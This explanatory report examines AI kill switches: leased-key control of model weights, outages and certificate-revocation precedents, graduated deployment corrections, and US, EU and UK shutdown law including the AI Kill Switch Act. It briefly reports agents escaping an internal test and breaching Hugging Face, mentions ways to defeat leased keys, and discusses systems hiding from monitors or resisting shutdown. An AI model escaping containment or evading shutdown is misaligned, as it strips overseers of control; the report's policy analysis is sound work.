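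On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it.

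The dispute creates a problem for anyone who wants developers to be able to stop every copy of their models. Anthropic's best answer to the Pentagon was that it had no such power. If it had kept a remote switch for safety reasons, Michael's original argument would have been much stronger.

### Leasing the key to a private copy

One technical proposal would give developers a kill switch for private copies. The developer encrypts the weights and lends the customer the key for a limited time. The key goes only to hardware that can prove which software it is running, a process called attestation. Some server processors and AI chips can already do this, and they also encrypt a running program's memory so that the machine's owner can't normally read it.

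If the travel company licensed a model on these terms, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends the company the encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own key server.
2. The company's machine starts the program that runs the model. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program, which would change if anybody altered the code.
3. The key server sends the machine a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the fingerprint and a new public key. The random number stops the company from reusing an old report.
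4. The key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and checks that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program.
5. It then encrypts the weights key so that only this program, on this machine, can open it. It attaches a lease of, say, 24 hours.
6. The program decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts answering questions. Before the lease ends, it has to repeat steps 3 to 5. If the key server refuses or doesn't reply, the program erases the weights and stops.

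Suppose the program gets its key at noon on Monday, and at 1 pm the developer decides to stop it. The model keeps running until noon on Tuesday, 23 hours later, because the weights are already in memory and the program doesn't contact the key server for each answer. The developer can only refuse the next renewal. A one-hour lease would cut the longest wait to an hour, but then a key server outage of more than an hour would stop every customer's copy.

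The lease stops a whole copy of the model. It can't block one traveller or employee, because attestation identifies hardware and software, not individual users, and the travel company still decides who may send questions.

The company owns the machine, so it could try to keep the model running. Unplugging the network cable wouldn't help, because the program stops when it can't renew. Setting the machine's clock back might work, unless the program gets the time from a source the owner can't change. A physical attack on the hardware is a more serious danger. In October 2025 university researchers described one called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the secret keys used to sign attestation reports. An owner with those keys could forge a report, obtain the weights key and keep an unprotected copy for good.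 Intel and AMD's protections aren't meant to cover physical attacks of this kind, but the owner of a private server has the physical access needed to attempt one.

Without breaking anything, the owner can also distil the model during the lease or install an open model on the same chips when the lease ends.

An isolated network can't contact the developer's key server. The military could run a key server inside the network, but it would then control the switch itself. Alternatively, somebody could carry in a signed renewal every 90 days. Anthropic could then disable the Pentagon's Claude by not signing the next renewal, which is close to what Michael accused it of being able to do. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept that for a system it relies on in combat.

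Encryption offers some protection against theft, because a thief who copies the encrypted weights from the travel company's disk can't use them without the key. But it doesn't help if the thief finds an unencrypted copy at the developer, or if the weights are already public.

### Is a universal switch impossible?

Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. People can choose from a huge number of models and agents, and nobody controls all of them. Rebholz suggests that companies control their own agents and keep other people's out, using familiar methods such as attack detection. He expects those defences to work against AI-enabled attacks, which he thinks will differ mainly in speed.

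Rebholz is right to doubt that a switch could stop every model. An order to a provider cannot disable a copy stored on someone's laptop, and leased keys work only for weights that the developer never released unencrypted.

But a switch might be useful without reaching every model. In December 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which offer them mainly as hosted services. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Large customers evidently think this gap matters. Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting where he threatened to blacklist Anthropic. In April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy the company's Mythos model.

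The gap also limits how long a cut-off is useful. If open models are six months behind, everyone will have access in about six months to capabilities that only hosted models have today, whatever the provider does. That may be long enough to fix the most urgent weaknesses, as one US official hoped to do while Fable 5 was locked down, but a permanent ban would achieve little after that.

Many kinds of misuse don't require the best model. A phishing gang that loses access to Claude can switch to an open model the same day, and its emails will probably be about as convincing.

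## What breaks when a model in wide use is shut off?

Shutting off a widely used model may disrupt a legitimate business more than a phishing gang. The gang can switch to another model in a day because it has little to rebuild and can tolerate a few bad emails. The business may have dozens of programs built around the model, staff who have learned how it responds, and customers waiting for answers. It may not even know which of its programs use the model.

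### How a business comes to depend on a model

The simplest kind of dependence is a direct call to the model. For example, a travel company's developers write the code that sends questions to the model, and the charges appear on the company's bill. If the model is shut off, the booking site shows an error and the developers know which code to check.

Dependence through purchased software is harder to see. Suppose the travel company's accounting package uses the same model to read invoices, under the software maker's API key. The company has no account with the model provider, so it gets no warning when the provider withdraws the model. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose agent enters new clients in the billing system, runs compliance checks and sends out terms. The practice might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for months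 could be disastrous. The article warns that contracts offer little protection, because under its standard terms Anthropic can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the customer's losses.

A business can start depending on a model without anyone deciding to use it if its software uses an alias that always points to the newest version. This could have happened with Fable 5. But an alias can also make a shutdown less disruptive, because the provider can point it back to an older model. A program that requests the suspended version by its exact name fails until somebody edits it.

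Software can still depend on a model after its calls to that model are removed. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ordinary code still runs without the model that wrote it, but programmers may struggle to maintain code they never fully understood, and prompts tuned for one model may work badly with another.

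### What sudden loss costs

Ordinary outages give some idea of what a shutdown would do. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted six major disruption days across the leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when US users reported more than ten times a service's normal number of problems, so the figures measure complaints, not hours or money lost.

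Claude had two outages on 13 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, the first began with an authentication fault that kept people from using the Claude website and Claude Code, and Anthropic declared it resolved after two hours. The second lasted about two and a half hours and also affected the API. The login fault more closely resembles an identity-based kill switch, because people who can't prove who they are can't use the model.

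A backup provider helps only if it is still working. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems on 3 September. A mass shutdown could also cause a second model to fail if everyone who lost the first sent their requests to it.

How much work people lose is less clear. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten people in South Korea, chosen for their heavy use of language models, go without them for four working days. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in some of their work. One worked overtime, and a junior developer said he couldn't catch a bug. Some also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own. The participants were mostly students and other people in their twenties, and they knew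 when they would get the models back.

An earlier and larger test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of Italian programmers that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work over a short period. Less experienced programmers did slightly better. The study is a reason to doubt alarming predictions, but programmers in 2023 mostly used ChatGPT for advice, and a company whose agents now do the programming would probably lose much more.

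The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how long a planned replacement can take. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated in March that swapping the model on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in the article that users who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes might keep looking for the same errors and miss different ones made by the new model.

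Any replacement system also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the military contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified systems were nearly ready to move. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October. It had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems. The move was faster than Saunders feared, but the Pentagon had kept Claude running while it prepared the replacements, which a business can't do if its provider obeys an emergency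 order to shut the model off.

### Apple and Facebook's internal apps

Companies have lost access before because an identity was withdrawn. In 2019 Apple let businesses install private apps on their employees' iPhones without using the App Store. Each business signed its apps with an enterprise certificate from Apple, and iPhones ran the apps only while the certificate was valid.

Facebook used its enterprise certificate to distribute a research app to members of the public and paid them to let it collect data from their phones. Apple revoked the certificate on 30 January. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019), Apple said the certificate programme was solely for distributing apps within an organisation, and that any developer who broke this rule would lose its certificates.

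Facebook had signed all its internal apps with the same certificate, so they stopped working too. Employees lost apps for messaging colleagues and using company transport, as well as test versions of Facebook and Instagram. The public versions were unaffected. Apple revoked Google's certificate a day later for a similar breach (Meyer, 2019, *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*), and both companies regained theirs by the end of that Thursday.

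Facebook's apps didn't come back as soon as the company regained permission. An executive told staff in an internal memo, published in Business Insider's *Facebook defends paying people to monitor them through its controversial app*, that the company had "a few dozen" apps to rebuild with a new certificate. Facebook started with the most heavily used ones, and employees then had to reinstall the rebuilt apps.

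A company that runs every agent on one API key could have the same problem as Facebook, because misuse by one program can take down all the others. Restoring a model should be easier. If the provider has only disabled the key, it can enable it again, and the customer's software should work without rebuilding. If the provider has deleted the key, someone has to install a new one in every program that used it.

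### DigiCert's 24 hours

DigiCert is a certificate authority, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Before issuing one, it checks that the customer controls the website's domain name. In one method, DigiCert gives the customer a random string of characters to add to the domain's public records, then looks for it there.

In some cases the string should have begun with an underscore, which keeps it from matching a real domain name. In July 2024, DigiCert (2024) announced that part of its system had left the underscore out, affecting about 0.4% of the relevant checks. The chance of a match was negligible, but industry rules still required DigiCert to revoke every affected certificate within 24 hours.

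DigiCert's incident report (Rowley, 2024) puts the number of certificates at 83,267. DigiCert took about 20 hours to find them and notify their owners, partly because the team with access to the data wasn't readily available. Some customers thought the notification email was phishing. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automatic systems couldn't finish within a day.

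Alegeus, which runs websites for employees' healthcare accounts, argued in court that revocation would cut people off from those accounts for a period it couldn't predict. About 20 hours after DigiCert's notice, a federal court in Utah temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), the court hadn't seen all the contract documents. The industry's rules require customers to accept that a certificate authority may revoke immediately.

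DigiCert had also been talking to browser makers about customers who ran critical infrastructure. Less than an hour after the court's order, it decided to allow delays of up to five days. It tried to limit the extra time to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to qualify that its staff couldn't review the claims in time. On 1 August it therefore postponed all remaining revocations until 3 August, except for customers who said they had finished replacing their certificates. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that a German telecommunications company still had to order Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates. DigiCert revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates on 3 August.

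A model provider that plans to spare hospitals during a shutdown has to know which accounts belong to hospitals before the emergency starts. It also needs a way to send customers warnings they will recognise as genuine, and it should expect some customers to ask a court for more time.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. DigiCert's customers needed only a replacement and time to install it, because a new certificate does the same job as the old one. But a different model gives different answers, and a barred caller can't simply ask for another key. The delay was also fairly harmless because nobody had shown that the certificates were being misused, whereas waiting five days to stop an agent attacking hospitals would be much harder to defend.

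### Measures short of a shutdown

A provider can reduce a danger in several ways without cutting everyone off. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of them and recommends preparing them before an incident. The table lists the main ones roughly in order of disruption, with the preparation each needs.

| Measure | Effect on customers | What has to exist beforehand |
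|---|---|---|
| Limit request rates | Heavy users slow down | Counters for each account, and a list of critical customers to exempt |
| Remove a capability | The model stops doing one thing, such as browsing the web | A separate control for each tool, and tested filters for dangerous answers |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Everyone else loses the model | Completed identity checks and an up-to-date list |
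| Fall back to an older model | Answers change and may get worse | An older model with enough spare computing power, and software tested with it |
| Suspend the model | Everyone loses it for a time | A stop control that covers every server and cloud partner, and backup plans for critical customers |
| Shut it down permanently | Everyone has to replace it | A plan for moving customers and for keeping or destroying the weights |

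Rate limits are useful when nobody knows who the attackers are. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which agents steal chip designs for unknown people. The provider responds by limiting the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. The limit can also hurt ordinary businesses. A limit of 500 requests an hour would block 97% of the traffic from an agent sending five a second, but it would also block 70% of the traffic from a booking site that normally sends 40,000 a day.

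Restricting access to vetted users doesn't keep attackers out if they can break into those users' accounts. In another of the paper's scenarios, people use a leaked open model to get around the filters on a stronger hosted one. The provider considers letting approved customers keep access but removes the model for everyone, because the attackers might be able to hack into approved accounts.

An older model is a good fallback if the danger comes from something only the newer one can do. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, so customers could switch to it. If the older model has the same weakness, the provider may have to withdraw both. The provider also has to pay for enough hardware to handle many customers switching at once, or the fallback will fail when they need it.

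For critical services, O'Brien and colleagues suggest backup plans that use ordinary software or human operators, and they want contracts to require them. Human backup only works if the service keeps people who can still do the job, because an ambulance service that has dismissed its dispatchers can't bring them back in ten minutes. The researchers add that for some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, limiting AI's involvement may be safer than relying on a fallback.

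Later work adds that the provider must know when to use these measures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls for continuous logging and for thresholds that the provider sets in advance. Software can apply a measure automatically when harm happens too fast for a person to react, but O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed.

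The best argument for milder measures may be that providers will use them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more software relies on it. If a provider's only options are to do nothing or to disconnect millions of people, it will probably wait too long.

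### When the switch itself is the danger

A system that can cut off any caller might block the wrong ones. An employee trying to block one reseller's IP address might enter a range that covers a whole cloud region. A faulty detector could close thousands of innocent accounts before anyone noticed. An insider at the provider with a grudge could disable a competitor's access or secretly restore a banned customer's.

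An attacker who seized the shutoff system could do the most damage. In March 2026 hackers got into the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that they apparently took over Intune, Stryker's device management tool, and used its remote-wipe feature to reset the company's devices. The feature exists so that companies can erase lost or stolen laptops, but it meant the hackers didn't need destructive software of their own.

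Someone who controlled a model provider's revocation system could delete every customer's key. Even if the provider regained control within an hour, customers might spend days installing new keys. A sensible precaution is to let the system disable keys in bulk but not delete them, and to require approval before it disables an unusually large number.

### Two approvals, recovery credentials and rehearsals

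After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA pointed companies to a setting in Intune that requires a second administrator to approve sensitive changes. TechSpective's *Stryker attack prompts CISA warning on endpoint management security* (2026) explains that with this setting on, an attacker can't wipe devices by taking over just one administrator's account.

The drawback is that somebody has to find the second person. Suppose a provider authorizes five managers to use its switch. Each manager answers an alarm within five minutes 90% of the time, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any given manager's account.

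| Who has to approve | Chance of a decision within five minutes | Chance that an attacker can use the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One named manager | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of the five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Two named managers | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of the five | 99.95% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from any two of the five managers is the best compromise. It is faster than relying on one named manager and ten times harder to abuse. But the calculation assumes that one manager's absence or stolen account doesn't make another's more likely. If all five are on the same flight, nobody can approve anything, and if they all use the same insecure login system, an attacker may get all five accounts at once.

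Requiring two approvals also slows the decision. The provider can require them only for actions that affect many customers, and let any manager disable a single key. If a whole model appears dangerous, one manager could pause it for 15 minutes while a second decides whether to extend the pause. An attacker who controlled one manager's account could then cause only a short outage, as long as the system prevented that account from pausing the model repeatedly.

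The provider also needs a way to undo a mistake. If its managers sign in through the same identity system that the switch controls, a bad order could lock them out along with everybody else. Recovery credentials that don't depend on that system avoid this. Keeping them offline, perhaps on security keys in two safes, makes them hard to steal but slow to use. They need their own controls, since anyone who stole them could let barred callers back in.

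Rehearsals show whether any of this works. After the DigiCert case, the certificate industry made them compulsory. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* required certificate authorities to have a plan for mass revocation by September 2025, test it every year and have an independent assessor review it. The plan must set out who does what, how to contact customers and how long each stage should take. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets the industry's rules, adopted a similar requirement, effective that December. DigiCert had only a day to act, and a rehearsal might have revealed beforehand that its data team was hard to reach.

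ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from such findings. The article recommends that businesses list the models they depend on and prepare fallbacks for their most important work. It warns that smaller firms are more exposed because they are less able to pay for several models.

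Talking through a shutdown is the easiest way to rehearse one and can't break anything, but it covers only the problems that people think of. Actually switching a model off finds more of them, but it causes a short outage, and the system might not come back properly. The travel company could disable its API key for ten minutes early on a Tuesday and see what stopped working. The accounting package would keep reading invoices because it uses its maker's key, so the company would also need the maker to take part in the test.

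## Who may order a cut-off, and what limits that power?

The travel company chooses when to disable its own key in a rehearsal, but in an emergency its provider or a government may make that choice without the company's agreement. Contracts give providers wide power to cut off customers. Governments have so far relied mostly on laws written for other purposes. The AI Kill Switch Act is the main American proposal to change that.

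### What a provider may do under its own terms

A provider doesn't need a court order to cut off a customer. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a business if it reasonably believes the business has broken its usage rules, or if it sees a risk to the service. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can appeal to the company that imposed it or sue for breach of contract, but neither is likely to get the booking site running again within a week.

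Someone inside the company also needs the authority to order a cut-off. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the staff who respond to alerts have it, and a doubtful case is supposed to end in a pause. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets customers halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, their company's entire account. A business that buys it should probably let any engineer on duty stop a session but allow only someone more senior to stop the account.

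### What governments can already order

The US government has already used export controls to order one cut-off, in June 2026. Export law suits this purpose badly because it regulates who receives a technology, while officials may be worried about what the technology can do. It also gives companies little protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the statute courts normally use to review federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable.

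The EU's AI Act contains two powers to stop AI. The first concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing one can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A recruiter could stop the screening software, but this wouldn't affect the hosted model it runs on or other companies using that model. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

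The second power is much broader and covers general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Except in urgent cases, the provider gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June.

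The Commission's power covers the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking customers in the EU. It would need to know its customers' locations but not their nationalities, and it can estimate location from billing and internet addresses. Some people would bypass the block with a VPN.

Britain has no law written for shutting down AI models. In a serious emergency, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations. Parliament must approve these within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Nobody has used the Act against an AI provider. Financial regulators have a more practical route. Once the Treasury designates a supplier as critical to the financial system, they can give it directions and, if it breaks their rules, restrict its services to financial firms. The Bank of England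 has suggested that organisations might have to build in a kill switch, but has not made this a requirement.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This would have covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not weights that somebody else had downloaded. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would also have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

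Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The AI law California adopted the next year requires safety plans and incident reports but no shutdown capability.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

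Under the text that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it passes two tests:

- The AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company operates the system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

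The revenue test exempts small firms but leaves gaps. A start-up could spend $300 million training a model and release it in March, and the Act wouldn't cover the company until the following January at the earliest, because it had no revenue the year before. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download is also exempt, since it doesn't offer a hosted service. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close such gaps without going back to Congress, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

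The Act is less clear about which copies a covered company must be able to stop. If the duty includes copies on customers' own hardware, Anthropic would have to build the remote control over the Pentagon's Claude that it told two courts it didn't have. If the duty excludes those copies, the Act doesn't cover the most sensitive installations. The department would have to settle this in its rules.

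### Four capabilities, one of which needs identity

Covered companies would have to maintain four technical capabilities:

| Capability | What the company has to identify | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from producing output | The model | Everyone |
| End user access | The model | Everyone |
| Suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use | The account, the person, or the requests that fit the pattern | Whoever matches, and anyone who shares their credential |
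| Shut the model down | The model | Everyone |

Only the third depends on knowing anything about the caller. A provider can already suspend an account, but it can't suspend one traveller who reaches the model through the travel company's key. To suspend a pattern of use, such as thousands of near-identical requests for the same dangerous information, the provider has to recognise the requests but doesn't need to know who sent them. Suspending a pattern may be the most useful of the three against resellers, who can replace a banned account within minutes but still have to send their customers' prompts.

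The company or the Secretary could identify who should be suspended. The grounds are broad, since an account need only pose a "risk" of an incident, of breaking the law or of breaking the provider's terms of service. However, the Secretary can order a suspension only after a covered incident has happened.

The four capabilities in the table are compulsory, but the department would only have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures closely follow the research on graduated responses, and the section's title uses the researchers' phrase "deployment corrections".

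### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four things has happened:

1. Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people died or the economic damage reached $100 million.
3. The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
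4. The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second sets a high bar, but the fourth sets no minimum level of harm. Suppose the travel company's agent cancels a stranger's flight because of a hostile email. The agent is pursuing a goal that neither the provider nor the travel company intended, so on a literal reading this is a loss of control. The Secretary couldn't reasonably shut down a model over one cancelled flight, because an order has to be proportionate to the incident. But the provider would apparently have to report it within 15 days of finding out. If providers took this literally, they could send the department so many reports of minor mishaps that a serious one might go unread.

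The definition mostly excludes deliberate misuse by people. If a gang uses a hosted model to write phishing emails, the model isn't hiding anything or pursuing its own goal. The government could act only if the damage reached the second threshold, and even then somebody might dispute whether the emails were the system's own conduct.

None of the four applies if the event happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation, so TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concludes that it might not have qualified for a shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the Act covers systems offered to outsiders.

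Homeland Security could argue that the test ended once the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers aren't one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a decent argument that the test was still under way. It is strange that the bill is unclear about the very incident that prompted it, and adding one sentence would fix this.

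The sponsors also cite the June suspension of Anthropic's models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law, and the bill addresses that problem. The bill seems unlikely to do so. In June, researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but such a weakness isn't an incident under any of the four headings, so Homeland Security would have had to wait for one. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter.

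### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but wouldn't need their consent or a judge's. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Department inspectors would then check its compliance.

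Suppose the company receives an order at noon on a Monday:

| Time | What the company can do | Is the model back? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Comply, and ask the Secretary to reconsider | No |
| Wednesday noon | This is the deadline for asking | No |
| The next Monday at noon | Get an answer, if it asked at the last minute. Silence counts as a refusal | Only if the Secretary agrees |
| Up to 60 days after the order | Ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it | Only if the court suspends or overturns the order |

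A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. This makes sense for a dangerous model, because a company could otherwise keep it running for a week just by making a request. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so the company could presumably file immediately and ask the judges to suspend the order.

The order has no expiry date. A shutdown justified by an emergency in March could still be in force in December, long after the company had fixed the fault, unless the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened. Britain's emergency regulations are better designed in this respect, because they need renewing every 30 days. The American bill could similarly make orders lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary showed that the danger remained. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing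 so.

After a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. A company that earns $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, might decide to pay the fine rather than comply. The government would then have to sue, and the bill lets the department refer the case to the Attorney General to do so.

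### Rival bills and where they stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If there is no vote by then, someone will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

A similarly named bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would instead let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul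 asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

Paul's prescription example is a fair criticism of an open-ended mandate. It applies less to Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds would exclude almost all medical software, though a hospital using a covered model could still lose access to it.

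The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is the closest of these bills to what Bocek proposed. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for controlling agents. These would cover how an organisation can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, monitor them, and revoke their access at any time. An organisation would also use "verifiable identity and provenance" to check who built and who operates each agent, rather than rely on a vendor's word.

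This could help with Parnes's problem of knowing which agent to stop. But the standards would bind only federal agencies and their contractors, so whoever sent a hostile agent into the network could ignore them. Palo Alto Networks, which now owns the business that Bocek came from, supports the bill and would presumably sell products that meet the standards.

The bill's status is slightly unclear. Gottheimer's office says it was introduced on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. It hasn't become law. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) discussed it as a proposal for the next Congress.

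A fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, is mainly about audits and incident reports, but it contains a stronger shutdown power than Lieu's. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before an incident occurred, and against a model that had never been released to the public. This bill would therefore cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face much more easily.

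| Bill | Who decides | What the decision could stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Anything from one account to the whole model | House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The model | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose systems the agent uses | One agent | Proposed in the House |
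| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, before an incident if necessary | A model's development, release or internal use | House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a rewrite under way |

The FRONTIER Act's future is tied to a dispute over how far it should override state law. As introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it would override some state rules on AI safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without him.

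Congress has shown little interest in any of this. Senator Mark Warner said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the bills' chances, but Trump can still veto them.

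### Should the government have this power?

Supporters start from a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Lieu's announcement that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. He is right about the United States. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, and OpenAI can stop a research job in 35 seconds, but both companies built those controls voluntarily. A competitor could save money by not building them, and nobody outside the company would know until a shutdown was needed.

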